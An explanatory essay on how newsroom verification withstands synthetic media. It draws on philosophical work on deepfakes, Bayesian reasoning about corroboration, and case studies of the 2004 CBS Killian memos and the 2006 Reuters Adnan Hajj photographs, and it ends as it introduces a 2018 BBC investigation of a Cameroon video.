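# Newsroom verification as a model for how institutions withstand synthetic media

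## What newsroom verification is and what generated media changes

Newsroom verification is how a news organisation checks whether a claim is true before publishing it. Reporters question witnesses, read records and compare pictures with other pictures, and then editors who took no part in the reporting look for weak points. For most of the last century, a photograph or film was a fairly reliable starting point because a convincing fake took skill, time and money. Synthetic media, meaning images, video, audio or documents made wholly or partly with generative AI, have removed most of those requirements. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, surveyed the image generators available by October 2026. The generators' makers advertise photorealistic scenes, readable text in many languages, faces that stay the same across pictures, and conversational editing, which lets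 a user who spots a flaw ask for its removal.

Newsrooms have long dealt with forged documents, retouched photographs and misdated video, often on deadline and sometimes badly. Their experience is useful to courts, companies and other bodies that have to act on pictures they did not take. How much of it applies to generated media depends on which parts of the verification process relied on pictures being hard to fake.

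### How a claim gets into print

A story usually begins with a person who claims to know something. The reporter has to establish how they know it (whether they saw it or heard about it from a colleague, for example) and what they stand to gain from publication. For a contested claim, many newsrooms apply a two-source rule, which requires the reporter to find a second source before the organisation reports the claim as fact. This helps only if the second source knows it independently of the first. If the first source is a minister, an aide who repeats what the minister told her does not corroborate the claim.

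An editor then asks what supports each statement in the draft. Sensitive stories also go to a standards editor, who oversees the organisation's rules on attribution and fairness, and to a lawyer, who considers whether the organisation could defend the story in court. Some outlets also employ fact-checkers to check the finished text, though reporters usually check their own work on breaking news. If a mistake gets through, the organisation publishes a correction, which sets the record straight and also discourages errors by making the mistake public under the organisation's name.

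*Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes these checks and where they fail. The report grew out of a June workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published it in July 2026. Competition to be first and deference to powerful sources both weaken the checks. Fact-checkers are often junior or freelance, and colleagues can easily overrule them. Most of the process happens out of sight, so many readers don't know it exists.

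### Authentication, verification, detection and transparency

Arguments about fake pictures tend to conflate several activities, including authentication and verification. Authentication means establishing that a file is what someone says it is, such as an unaltered photograph by a named photographer, while verification means establishing that the claim made with the file is true.

Schellmann and colleagues use a photograph of a missile remnant outside an Israeli school to distinguish whether an image is genuine from whether the claims about it are true. A newsroom might establish that a real camera photographed a real piece of metal at a real school. That would not show that the metal came from an Iranian missile, or that the missile fell there on the day in question. Reporters at The New York Times consulted experts to determine where the fragment came from, which even a thorough examination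 of the file could not have established.

Provenance is the history of a file, including who has handled it. It is evidence for authentication, though Schellmann and colleagues use the two words almost interchangeably. A signed provenance record under the C2PA standard, for instance, can show which camera took a picture and how someone edited it afterwards, but it doesn't help answer the question about the missile.

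Detection means estimating, from a file's own contents, whether someone generated or altered it. Detectors can find evidence that an image was generated more easily than they can confirm that one is genuine. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) illustrates this with two pictures of Senator Mitch McConnell. In early July 2026, a fake photograph of him on life support spread on social media, and detection tools eventually identified it by an invisible watermark that some AI generators embed. A few days later, his office released a genuine photograph to end the speculation. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others reported a low probability, but none could prove that it was real. A genuine photograph need not carry any mark comparable to a generator's watermark, so the most a detector can report is that it found no sign of AI. Journalists at the June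 workshop also complained that a reporter who is told an image is 70% likely not to be AI-generated can neither publish on that basis nor explain the figure to readers.

Finally, transparency means showing the audience how the organisation reached its conclusion. Some newsrooms print a sidebar on how they reported a story or link to the raw documents. This lets outsiders judge the work instead of trusting it, though it adds no evidence about the event.

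### Rini: recordings keep speakers honest

Some years before fakes were good, philosophers began asking what convincing ones would do to public knowledge. Regina Rini of York University gave the most developed warning in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). She starts from testimony, the philosophers' word for learning something because somebody told you. People could know very little without it. She argues that relying on it is reasonable partly because speakers have a reputation to protect, since a person who regularly passes on falsehoods will come to be known as a liar or an idiot.

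Recordings strengthen that incentive. Sometimes they disprove a particular statement, which Rini calls acute correction. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him, until he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. More often, recordings affect what people say even when nobody plays them. People who describe a public event know that a phone or security camera may have recorded it, so they have a reason to be careful. Rini calls this passive regulation and thinks it matters more than acute correction. The "epistemic backstop" in her title refers to both effects together.

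She next argues that recordings can check testimony because they are not themselves testimony. A painting, by contrast, gives the viewer only the painter's word. She recalls seeing Leo von Klenze's picture of a ruined temple at Agrigento, which clashed with her own memory of the place. A photograph showed that Klenze had moved things for the sake of the composition. If a recording also depended on its maker's word, it would only add to the testimony in dispute.

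Deepfakes, recordings fabricated by machine learning, would gradually take it away. Rini expects a series of "backstop crises", in which a public figure disowns a damaging recording and nobody can settle the dispute. Even if viewers don't fall for a fake, the dispute is enough to make them question the next recording. Once speakers notice that they can always claim a recording is fake, they have less incentive to speak carefully.

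People have known for decades that photographs are easy to alter, and they still believe one another most of the time, which is an obvious objection to worries about synthetic video. Rini has several replies. Moving pictures grip people more than stills do. Machine learning lets a faker answer a challenge with new footage overnight, and lets propagandists flood a debate with contradictory clips. Her most revealing reply is that video has been acting as the backstop for photographs. When an odd still of Joe Biden apparently nibbling his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist went looking for the video. On this account, photographs did lose standing, and people coped by turning to video. Whether they can cope if video loses standing too depends on what other evidence is available.

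Rini herself calls the consequences speculative, and her estimate that people might have little reason to trust strangers "within a few years" looks too early. Schellmann and colleagues, writing six years later, still see two possible futures, one of general disbelief and one in which people continue to trust a smaller set of producers. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argued that the technology was not particularly well suited to producing believable political falsehoods. That was easier to argue in 2022 than it is now. The incentive argument holds either way, because it depends only on people thinking a fake is possible.

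### Fallis: what a clip is worth

Don Fallis of Northeastern University asked a narrower question about how much a viewer learns from a video. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the information videos carry, using an account of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument with Fallis's own example. A coral snake's coloured bands signal to predators that it is venomous, but some harmless king snakes have very similar bands. Where there are many king snakes, the bands give a predator less information, even when the snake is a real coral snake. Similarly, convincing fakes make it more likely that a video will show something that never happened, so even a genuine video is weaker evidence than it used to be.

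A standard rule of probability makes this exact. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a claim with one chance in five of being true has odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

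Suppose a newsroom hears that a missile has hit a school and puts the odds at 1 to 4, because many such rumours prove false. Then a clip of the strike arrives. If the strike happened, the chance that such a clip would turn up is, say, 60%. If it didn't, somebody would have had to fake one, and when that was hard the chance was perhaps 2%. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 2, or 30, so the posterior odds are 30 to 4, a probability of about 88%. If faking becomes easier and the chance of such a clip without a strike rises to 20%, the ratio drops to 3. Even an identical clip would then give odds of only 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. If fakes became as likely as real footage, the ratio would be 1 and the clip would leave the odds unchanged. Fallis had this limiting case in mind when he told Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that videos and photographs could become "no more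 evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

The arithmetic is hard to fault, so the dispute is about how large the lower number is. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) extend Fallis's comparison with biology and point out that animal signals stay reliable despite mimics. Sender and receiver may share an interest in honesty, as hungry nestlings and their parents do. Some signals are physically hard to fake, such as a funnel-web spider's shaking of its web, which depends on the spider's actual weight. Honest signals may take fewer resources than dishonest ones, and some animals punish cheats. They conclude that video will probably remain reliable, but grant that some of these safeguards may be weakening. If Wu and colleagues are right about the products on sale, the physical difficulty and expense of faking still images had largely disappeared by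 late 2026. Shared interest and punishment remain, but they depend on the people who supply a picture, and no one can judge them from the picture itself.

Harris adds that the damage fakes do depends on how probable a relevant and convincing fake is. He argues that existing fakes can't be all that matters, because a genuine clip would then be safe evidence even if a rival campaign had been about to forge the same scene. Nor can the mere possibility of a fake be enough, since nobody could then ever have learned anything from a photograph. A video of a politician uttering a slur therefore deserves more suspicion than a video of the same politician uttering a platitude. Both are equally easy to make, but hardly anyone would bother to forge the platitude. An editor who asks who would have wanted a clip to exist is estimating the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

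### Habgood-Coote: the trust was always in people

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023) of the University of Leeds argues that Rini gets the past wrong because she allows for only two kinds of reliance, on one's own senses or on another individual's word. On Habgood-Coote's account, people also rely on groups that follow shared rules. Someone who reads a thermometer depends, without thinking about it, on those who designed, calibrated and maintained it. Cameras are instruments too, and on this view press photographs were credible because the trade treated manipulation as unprofessional and punished it. If that is right, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse but do not turn one kind of knowledge into another.

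He supports this with history, much of it from the scholars Mia Fineman and Andie Tucher. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert sold montages of communard atrocities that put real people's heads on actors' bodies and gave precise dates in the captions. Film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles from the Spanish-American War. "Everybody 'fakes'," wrote the editor of a photography magazine in 1898. Newspaper reporters of the 1880s had used the word neutrally, for adding invented colour to a story. By the late 1890s they saw themselves as professionals committed to facts and used it as an insult, and news photographers later did the same. Faking a photograph was no harder than before, but a news photographer caught doing it now had a reputation to lose.

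This history is good evidence that rules and reputations can sustain trust when the technology cannot. It is also relevant to Rini's worst case. In a footnote, Habgood-Coote suggests that recordings may never have been the only foundation for testimony, and that people have perhaps always checked many sources against one another. If so, the loss of one check is serious but not fatal to trust in testimony.

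The argument is limited because professional rules bind only members of the profession. An agency can dismiss a photographer, but it has no hold over a stranger who posts a clip from a city under bombardment. Newsrooms now depend heavily on such strangers, so they have to check that material themselves. Habgood-Coote's remarks on the technology have also dated. In 2023 he called most deepfakes "superbly janky", stressed the skill they took to make, and proposed taking down open-source tools as an easy remedy. But Wu and colleagues list image models that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, beyond the reach of a hosting company's moderators.

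He also does not defend newspapers as they are. His examples include publications that faked pictures themselves, such as the Evening Graphic, a New York tabloid that printed composite scandal pictures in the 1920s. If belief in a report depends on the practice behind it, that practice has to be good, and readers need a way to tell that it is. A newsroom that doesn't show its checks may deserve to be believed yet give readers little reason to believe it.

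### Why independent evidence multiplies and copies do not

If a single clip is weaker evidence than before, a newsroom can compensate with corroboration, which is support from evidence that does not depend on the item being tested. In the earlier example, the odds that the strike happened started at 1 to 4, and the weakened clip had a ratio of 3. A reporter then phones a resident near the school, who has not seen the clip and describes an explosion. Such an account might be four times as likely if the strike happened as if it did not. A hospital's admissions log also shows a group of injured children that afternoon, which might be five times as likely if the strike happened. The combined ratio is 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, so the odds rise to 60 to 4, or 15 to 1. That is a probability of about 94%, far higher than any one of these items would give alone.

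Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, given whether the strike happened, learning of one item doesn't change the chance of getting the next. Otherwise, the correct ratio for the second item is its probability given the claim *and the first item*, divided by its probability given that the claim is false *and the first item*. For example, if two accounts repost a dramatic video that is already online, the reposts are about as likely whether the video is real or fake, so each has a ratio of about 1 and adds almost nothing. An editor who treats the three posts as separate evidence will multiply 3 × 3 × 3 and get 27, when the correct combined ratio is about 3.

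| Evidence in hand | Combined ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| The clip and two reposts, counted correctly | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| The clip and two reposts, counted as independent | 27 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| The clip, the resident and the hospital log | 60 | 15 to 1 | 94% |

Many cases fall in between. A resident who watched the clip before the reporter called may be partly describing the video, so her ratio might be 1.5 instead of 4. Reporters therefore need to ask what a witness has already seen and trace each copy of a video back to its first appearance.

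Generated media make this condition harder to meet. Rini recounts that in 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm, and said that none of the cameras present had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. These were close to decisive because nobody could have produced two matching fakes to order. One person can now do so with still images. Google says its Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps five characters consistent across its output, and Wu and colleagues conclude that pictures derived from common references are weak independent corroboration. A second angle from an unknown account may therefore add no more evidence than a repost.

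Schellmann and colleagues warn that a website, an organisation's records or the person on a video call may now be fabricated, not just pictures. Workshop participants said that reporters often have no reliable way to confirm that a caller is human. A determined hoaxer could supply the clip, the eyewitness and the web page of the clinic that treated the wounded, making one source look like three. The ratio of 5 for the hospital log in the example is justified only if the reporter reached the hospital by a route the hoaxer did not provide, such as a switchboard number from an old directory or a doctor the paper has dealt with before.

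By the same arithmetic, a detector's score of 70% is not enough on its own to use as evidence. A reporter would also need to know how often the tool gives that score to genuine files compared with fakes of the kind in circulation.

### The liar's dividend

Easily made fakes also help people who want to discredit a real recording. In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that as the public learns how convincing fakes can be, some people will try to escape accountability by dismissing authentic video and audio as fake. They called the advantage these people gain the liar's dividend.

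Rini describes two cases from 2018 in which people cast doubt on a recording, with different results. When a Japanese reporter released a recording of sexual harassment by Junichi Fukuda, a senior finance official, Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his. The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months, and some opponents, who stood to gain from doubt about the video, said it was machine-made. The video was probably real, since Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

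A bare denial is very weak evidence. An innocent politician will almost certainly call a damaging clip fake, and a guilty one is nearly as likely to. If the chances are 100% and 90%, the denial favours innocence by a ratio of only 1.1, and an editor's view should hardly change. The denial persuades listeners because of what they already believe about fakes, and they are partly right, since a clip that favours guilt by a ratio of 3 does leave room for doubt. Schellmann and Kshirsagar write that dismissing something true takes almost no effort, while checking it is slow and expensive.

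The more a case rests on a recording alone, the more someone gains by calling the recording fake. Rini imagines Nixon claiming that his enemies had used voice-cloning software to fake the tape of his order to the CIA. Even if today's software had existed, he would have had trouble convincing people, because the tape came from a recording system he had installed in his own office and he had handed it over himself.

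## Forged memos at CBS and altered photographs at Reuters, 2004 to 2006

Much as people trusted Nixon's tape because they knew where it came from, picture editors have usually trusted a photograph because a photographer they employed had taken it and sent it in. Digital retouching weakened that assurance well before generative AI, because the photographer or a designer could change a picture in minutes without marking a negative.

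### Retouching rules before 2004

In February 1982, National Geographic put the pyramids of Giza on its cover. The photograph was horizontal and the cover vertical, so the magazine's staff digitally moved one pyramid closer to another. Wilbur Garrett, the editor, defended this as equivalent to having the photographer stand a few feet to one side. The change didn't mislead readers about anything important, but critics wondered what else an editor might alter if he was willing to move a pyramid to fit a layout.

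By about 1990, the Associated Press and the National Press Photographers Association, an American professional body, both had written rules against altering the content of a news picture. Such rules generally permit traditional darkroom adjustments, such as cropping, correcting colour and lightening or darkening an area, but forbid adding, removing or moving anything in the picture. They show honest photographers what is allowed but don't help an editor find out who has broken them.

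In March 2003, Brian Walski, a staff photographer for the Los Angeles Times, took several frames of a British soldier directing Iraqi civilians near Basra. He liked the soldier's gesture in one and the position of a man carrying a child in another, so he combined them. The paper ran the composite on its front page, and other papers in the same group, including the Hartford Courant, used it too. Someone at the Courant noticed that a few of the civilians in the background appeared twice. The Los Angeles Times dismissed Walski and printed the two original frames beside the composite. The rule against altering news photographs gave the paper clear grounds for punishing him, but its editors had already approved the composite, presumably because it came from a colleague they had no reason to doubt.

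### How the memos reached CBS

CBS made a similar mistake with documents the following year. On 8 September 2004, eight weeks before a presidential election, the programme 60 Minutes Wednesday broadcast a segment about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard during the Vietnam War. Dan Rather, the network's anchor, reported that Bush had received special treatment. He showed four memos, supposedly from the personal files of Bush's squadron commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, who had died in 1984. In one, Killian suspended Bush from flying, and in another he complained of pressure to "sugar coat" Bush's rating.

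CBS also had an on-camera interview with Ben Barnes, a former speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, who said he had helped Bush get into the Guard. But the memos were new, and they appeared to give a dead officer's own account.

Mary Mapes, the producer, had obtained the papers from Bill Burkett, a retired officer of the Texas Army National Guard. He gave her two on 2 September and four more on 5 September, three days before the broadcast. Burkett had already publicly accused Bush's aides of having Guard files cleaned out, so he was not a neutral source. He told Mapes that another former Guard officer, George Conn, had given him the memos, but nobody at CBS confirmed this with Conn before the broadcast. Burkett later said instead that a woman calling herself Lucy Ramirez had arranged for a stranger to hand him the papers at a livestock show in Houston, and that he had copied them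 and burned what he was given. CBS could not find her. Burkett admitted misleading Mapes about the source but denied forging anything, and nobody has established who made the memos.

CBS therefore had no reliable chain of custody, a documented account of who has held a piece of evidence, which courts also ask for. Few people at the network knew this. In CBS's *Leslie Moonves Issues Statement in Response to Panel Report* (2005), the network's chief executive reported an independent panel's finding that Mapes and her team had repeatedly called the source "unimpeachable" and said he had no axe to grind. The panel also found that the executives responsible for checking the segment made little or no attempt to find out who he was.

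### What the examiners told the producers

The team sent papers to four document examiners, who had only photocopies. Ink and paper can give clues to a document's age, typewriter keys dent the page, and a signature shows changes in pen pressure. Photocopies lose all of this evidence. An examiner with only a copy also can't rule out that someone pasted a genuine signature from another letter under a new text.

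All four examiners warned that they could not authenticate the documents from copies. Two, Emily Will and Linda James, raised further objections, which the producers discounted. Only one examiner tentatively matched one signature to a known sample of Killian's, so CBS broadcast three of the memos with no handwriting evidence to support them. According to CBS, nobody told the people vetting the segment about the warnings or the objections. They heard instead that expert support was ample.

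The producers thought they had other support. Mapes had read the memos over the telephone to Bobby Hodges, a retired general who had been Killian's superior, and she took his answers as confirmation. Hodges later said he had assumed the memos were handwritten, and he called them fakes when he saw them. CBS also gave copies to the White House on the morning of the broadcast. Dan Bartlett, Bush's communications director, did not dispute them, and the team took this as a sign that they were genuine. But Bartlett had a few hours and no originals, so he would probably have responded in much the same way to a forgery, which means that his response had a likelihood ratio close to 1 in the earlier arithmetic.

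Mapes also argued that the memos fitted Bush's official Guard records. This deserved some weight, but less than she gave it, because many of those records were already public and a forger could have worked from them. The fit was also imperfect. One memo, dated August 1973, described Killian as under pressure from Colonel Walter Staudt, who had retired from the Guard more than a year earlier. The date did not prove forgery, since a retired colonel can still pressure former subordinates, but it was a discrepancy that CBS could check without forensic skill by asking people who had served with both men.

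### Why nobody stopped the broadcast

Before the broadcast, Yvonne Miller, an associate producer at CBS, told Mapes that she was unsure about both the story and the memos. Miller had joined the story six days before it aired and had never worked with Mapes. The panel found that nobody gave her concerns proper consideration. CBS kept her on and said that she might have made the difference with the smallest encouragement from her bosses.

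Those bosses trusted Mapes, who had recently broken the story of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib. Josh Howard had run the programme only since June, and this was his first big story. His deputy asked few searching questions about the sources or the documents. Rather had spent the preceding days covering the Republican convention and then a hurricane in Florida. The panel found that he asked the right questions at first but accepted firm assurances that the memos were authentic.

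The team also hurried because they thought competitors were close. In the explanation quoted by PBS (2005), the panel cited competition, a new management team, and "great deference given to a highly respected producer" and to the anchor. Andrew Heyward, the president of CBS News, had told his subordinates not to let the production team "stampede" them. Nobody turned this sensible advice into a check, such as requiring Howard to telephone the examiners himself, and a general instruction to be careful doesn't give a nervous editor a specific reason to hold a story.

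### Twelve days of defence

Within hours, a commenter on the conservative website Free Republic challenged the memos, pointing out that they had the proportional spacing of a word processor. The next day Charles Johnson, who ran the blog Little Green Footballs, typed one of them into Microsoft Word with its default settings and laid the result over the CBS copy. The two matched almost exactly, down to the line breaks.

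Johnson also had only a copy, but letter shapes and line breaks largely survive photocopying. A copy may be enough to show that a document is fake even when it can't show that the document is genuine, and AI detectors have the same limitation.

Some critics wrongly claimed that no typewriter of the early 1970s could produce proportional spacing or a small raised "th". IBM had sold proportional machines for decades, and some of Bush's undisputed Guard records contained a raised "th". CBS focused on such errors in its replies but didn't explain why a memo from 1973 should match a modern program's default layout.

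CBS stood by the memos for twelve days. Its managers let the people whose story was being challenged produce follow-up reports defending it. Heyward ordered a new examination of the source and the documents, but the panel found that his staff did not carry it out promptly or systematically. When Howard suggested backing away from the memos, Betsy West, the senior vice president above him, kept defending them.

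On 15 September, CBS broadcast an interview with Marian Carr Knox, who had been Killian's secretary. She said that she had not typed the memos and thought they were fakes, but that they reflected what Killian had believed. Her account supported part of the story while casting doubt on the documents, which helps show the difference between verification and authentication. If CBS had found her a week earlier, it could have reported what she remembered and left the memos out.

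USA Today reported on the memos the day after the broadcast, using copies that also came from Burkett. Readers could easily have taken its report as corroboration, even though both news organisations had the same source.

On 20 September, Rather and Heyward acknowledged that CBS could not authenticate the memos and should not have used them.

### What the panel decided

CBS News asked Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, and Louis Boccardi, a former head of the Associated Press, to examine how the segment had been prepared and broadcast. They interviewed 66 people, 32 of them from CBS, and published a 224-page report in January 2005. They found that the programme had failed to take basic journalistic steps, and that its producer had ignored information in her own files that cast doubt on the story.

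The panel did not decide whether the memos were forged. Peter Tytell, a typewriter expert it consulted, concluded that they were made on a computer in Times New Roman. The panel found his reasoning persuasive but was not certain that he had ruled out every typewriter of the period. It also did not find that political bias motivated the segment, though it criticised Mapes for calling an adviser to John Kerry, Bush's opponent, at Burkett's request.

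This restraint left room for dissent. *The Flawed Report on Dan Rather* (Goodale, 2005), a review in The New York Review of Books, objected to the report and still called the documents "allegedly forged". Mapes has also continued to argue that nobody has proved them false. The word "allegedly" was fair, given the panel's own findings. But a news organisation that presents a document as evidence is responsible for establishing where it came from, and CBS had not done so. Whether the memos were forged matters a great deal to Burkett's reputation, but less to whether CBS should have aired the story.

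### What CBS changed

CBS fired Mapes and asked West, Howard and Howard's deputy to resign. Heyward kept his job, and Rather, who had already announced he would step down as anchor, faced no further penalty.

The new rules dealt mostly with who had to know what before a broadcast. CBS created the post of senior vice president for standards, to review confidential sources before an investigation went ahead and to judge whether the authentication or chain of custody of outside documents, video and photographs was complete. Staff with doubts could go to this executive in confidence, which Miller had not been able to do. Producers had to tell their superiors about evidence against a story as well as evidence for it. Senior managers had to know an anonymous source's name and any relevant background "when appropriate", which left them considerable discretion.

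One rule addressed the twelve days CBS had spent defending its report. If anyone seriously challenged a report, a separate team, led by someone who had not worked on it, would take the lead in covering the challenge. The reporters who made a story know it best, but they also have the most to lose from finding it false. The rule is probably the most transferable of the changes, because it doesn't require anyone to predict how the next mistake will happen.

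The reforms did not prevent a similar failure in 2013. The original 60 Minutes broadcast an account by a security contractor, Dylan Davies, of what he had seen and done during the 2012 attack on the American mission in Benghazi. Davies had given the FBI a different account. CBS defended the report for more than a week before withdrawing it. An internal review by Al Ortiz, by then the network's head of standards, found that the team had not used the wider reporting resources of CBS News to check his story. A standards executive can insist on a missing check only if the producers disclose enough to show that it is missing, and an admired team can still persuade its colleagues that it has checked a story properly.

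### Adnan Hajj's smoke and flares

Reuters had its own failure during the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelance photographer, had worked for the agency from 1993 to 2003 and again from 2005, mostly covering sport. On 5 August, Reuters distributed his photograph of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air raid. Somebody had made the smoke thicker and darker with the clone tool, a photo-editing tool that copies one patch of a picture onto another. The copying was clumsy and left the same round puffs repeated in columns up the picture.

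Charles Johnson noticed the repetition and pointed it out on Little Green Footballs the same day. On 6 August, Reuters withdrew the picture with a picture kill, an instruction to clients to stop using an image and remove it, and sent out an unaltered version with visibly less smoke. Agencies have since also issued picture kills for official photographs from palaces and presidents.

Another blog then questioned Hajj's 2 August photograph of an Israeli F-16 over Nabatiyeh, in southern Lebanon. Reuters confirmed that the plane had dropped one flare, but the published picture showed three. The caption also described the flares, which pilots release to confuse heat-seeking missiles, as missiles fired in an air strike. That caption would have misled readers even if the photograph had been unaltered, so a check for cloned pixels would have caught only part of the error.

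Hajj denied intending to deceive anyone. He said he had been trying to remove dust marks and had made mistakes while working in bad light. Dust removal might explain a small blemish in the sky, but it is hard to see how it could have added two flares to a picture.

Reuters had ended its relationship with Hajj on 6 August over the smoke picture. On 7 August, after confirming the second alteration, it withdrew all 920 of his photographs from its database. Tom Szlukovenyi, the agency's global picture editor, said that most of those examined so far were unaltered. He explained that Hajj had sent most of his work through an editor in Beirut, but that both altered photographs were among 43 he had filed directly to the agency's global desk since the start of the war.

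The chance that two pictures drawn at random from the 920 would both belong to a particular group of 43 is about 1 in 470, which is some reason to think that the direct route mattered. The figure overstates the case, because the 920 included many sports pictures that nobody had much reason to alter or inspect closely, while the 43 all came from a war that bloggers were watching. An editor in Beirut could see the skyline, knew roughly how bad the raid had been and could question the photographer the same day, whereas an editor on the global desk had the file and its caption, along with many others.

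### What Reuters changed

Reuters immediately tightened its filing procedure in Lebanon and restricted the editing of Middle East pictures on the global desk to senior staff. In January 2007, it announced the results of an internal investigation. David Schlesinger, the editor-in-chief, said he was not satisfied with the oversight that had let two manipulated pictures reach clients. The agency had taken disciplinary action, including dismissing a senior picture editor, and had put an experienced editor in charge of photography in the region.

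Reuters also published detailed rules for Photoshop. Photographers could crop, adjust levels and make minor colour corrections. They could not add or delete anything, and they could use the clone tool only to remove dust. If a picture needed more work, they had to ask the desk to do it, because staff there had better screens and a supervisor nearby. Under this rule, Hajj could not have blamed bad light. The rule also moved riskier editing to the desk, where a second person could see both the original and the result.

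Schlesinger had said the previous month that Reuters was working with Adobe and Canon on an audit trail that would let editors see how someone had changed a photograph. Such a trail could record the cloning of a patch of smoke but would not have caught the mistaken caption.

The new rules also did not cover every way a picture can mislead. They permitted cropping, which can remove something readers need to see. In 2010, Reuters distributed photographs taken aboard a Turkish ship that Israeli commandos had raided on its way to Gaza. Its editors had cropped out a knife in an activist's hand. Reuters said they had trimmed the edges in the normal course of editing, and it released the full version after critics, again including Johnson, pointed out the crop.

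### Withdrawing a photographer's whole archive

Reuters had reason to withdraw 920 photographs because of two, even though it believed that most of the others were sound. Newspapers that bought its pictures could not inspect each one, so they relied on the agency's assurance. After August 2006, Reuters couldn't give that assurance for Hajj's work without reviewing everything he had filed. The withdrawal also made the penalty far larger than the gain from a more dramatic column of smoke. Habgood-Coote credits this kind of professional sanction with keeping press photographs trustworthy, and it worked on a freelancer as well as it would have on an employee.

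The Associated Press went further in 2014. Narciso Contreras, a freelance photographer who had shared in the agency's Pulitzer Prize for pictures of the Syrian war, told his editors that he had removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a photograph of a rebel fighter. The agency reviewed nearly 500 of his pictures and found no other alteration, but it still stopped working with him and withdrew all of them from its public archive.

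After that review, doubt about the remaining pictures can't have been the main reason for withdrawing them, so the withdrawal was a punishment and a warning to others. But the public lost access to authentic pictures of a war that few photographers had managed to cover, and photographers who had made small alterations learned that confessing could get all their work withdrawn. An agency could keep most of the deterrent by ending its relationship with the photographer and leaving the pictures it has checked in the archive, with a note explaining what happened.

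### Why Reuters was quicker than CBS

Reuters withdrew the smoke picture about a day after distributing it, while CBS took twelve days to stop defending the memos. The difference was partly due to the evidence. Anyone could see the repeated puffs of smoke, and Reuters could put an unaltered frame beside the altered one. CBS had no original to compare, and its critics were arguing about typewriters, which some of them got wrong.

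Reuters had an easier decision to make than CBS, though it may well have behaved better too. An agency has a standard notice for telling clients not to print a picture they may be about to use. Withdrawing an image is routine there, and an editor can do it without first deciding whether anyone lied. CBS had no comparable procedure for a segment that its own anchor had presented. Reuters was also parting with a freelance, whereas CBS would have had to disown one of its most admired producers and the network's best-known face.

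### Spotting fakes and controlling the route

CBS had access to the expertise to spot the problem before the broadcast. The examiners had warned the producers and Miller had voiced her doubts, but these concerns never got past the producers to the people with the authority to delay the story. More forensic expertise would have made little difference unless the experts could speak to someone outside Mapes's team.

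Reuters is a less clear case. A blogger noticed the altered smoke on a computer screen after the agency's global desk had missed it, so better training might have caught it. The flares were harder to detect because they looked plausible, and an editor who had never seen the original would have needed either suspicion or local knowledge to question them. Reuters responded to both problems by setting rules on photographers' use of software and placing senior editors where the pictures came in.

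Outsiders were able to expose the errors in both cases because the material was public. CBS had put the memos on its website, and Reuters' photographs appeared on news sites around the world. Johnson's comparison with Word was persuasive because any reader could repeat it. He and many other critics were hostile to the organisations they were checking, which gave them the patience to look and affected where they looked. Some of the same blogs accused news photographers of staging pictures of dead children at Qana, in southern Lebanon, and the agencies rejected that charge. A hostile reader's finding deserves the same test as anyone else's, but an organisation that relies on such readers will mostly hear about mistakes whose exposure helps one side, and only after publication.

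### Whether crude fakes teach anything about good ones

A reasonable objection is that these were bad fakes. A competent forger would have found an old typewriter, and a current image generator can thicken smoke without repeating any part of it. People also know about these cases only because somebody noticed them, so better forgeries from the period may be missing from the record. Contreras's alteration hints at this, since it apparently went unnoticed for months until he mentioned it himself.

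The objection holds for the bloggers' methods. Overlaying a memo on a Word document exposes a forgery only if the forger used Word, and looking for repeated smoke exposes an altered photograph only if the retoucher was careless. As fakes improve, outsiders will catch fewer errors of this kind, so newsrooms will have to catch more of them themselves.

A better forgery does much less damage to the other checks. If somebody had typed the Killian memos on a typewriter from 1972, CBS would still have had photocopies from a man with a grievance, an account of their origin that nobody had confirmed with Conn, and a secretary who said she had not typed them. A telephone call to Conn or Knox before the broadcast would have tested the story equally well, however good the typing was. A more careful forger might have invented a better origin for the papers, perhaps with an accomplice to vouch for it,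 so these checks can fail. But they force the forger to deceive people whom the reporter chooses and contacts independently.

Comparing photographs of the same scene exposed a more skilful alteration at the Toledo Blade, a newspaper in Ohio. In March 2007, Allan Detrich photographed a college baseball team kneeling in front of a banner after a bus crash had killed several of the players. He removed a pair of legs that were visible below the banner. The change couldn't be detected from his picture alone, but the legs appeared in pictures taken by photographers from other papers who had stood near him. The Blade then checked the 947 photographs he had submitted that year and found that he had altered 79. There was probably no other photographer beside Hajj when the F-16 passed over Nabatiyeh. For a picture like that, an agency has to rely on the photographer's original files and on an editor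 close enough to ask him what he saw.

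## Checking eyewitness video: the BBC's Cameroon investigation of 2018

A news agency can question its own photographer and ask for the original files, but when a stranger posts a clip from a phone, a newsroom often doesn't know the person's name. News desks spent about a decade after 2005 learning to check this kind of material. In 2018, a BBC team used those methods to check a video of soldiers killing women and children. The person who filmed it was never likely to come forward.

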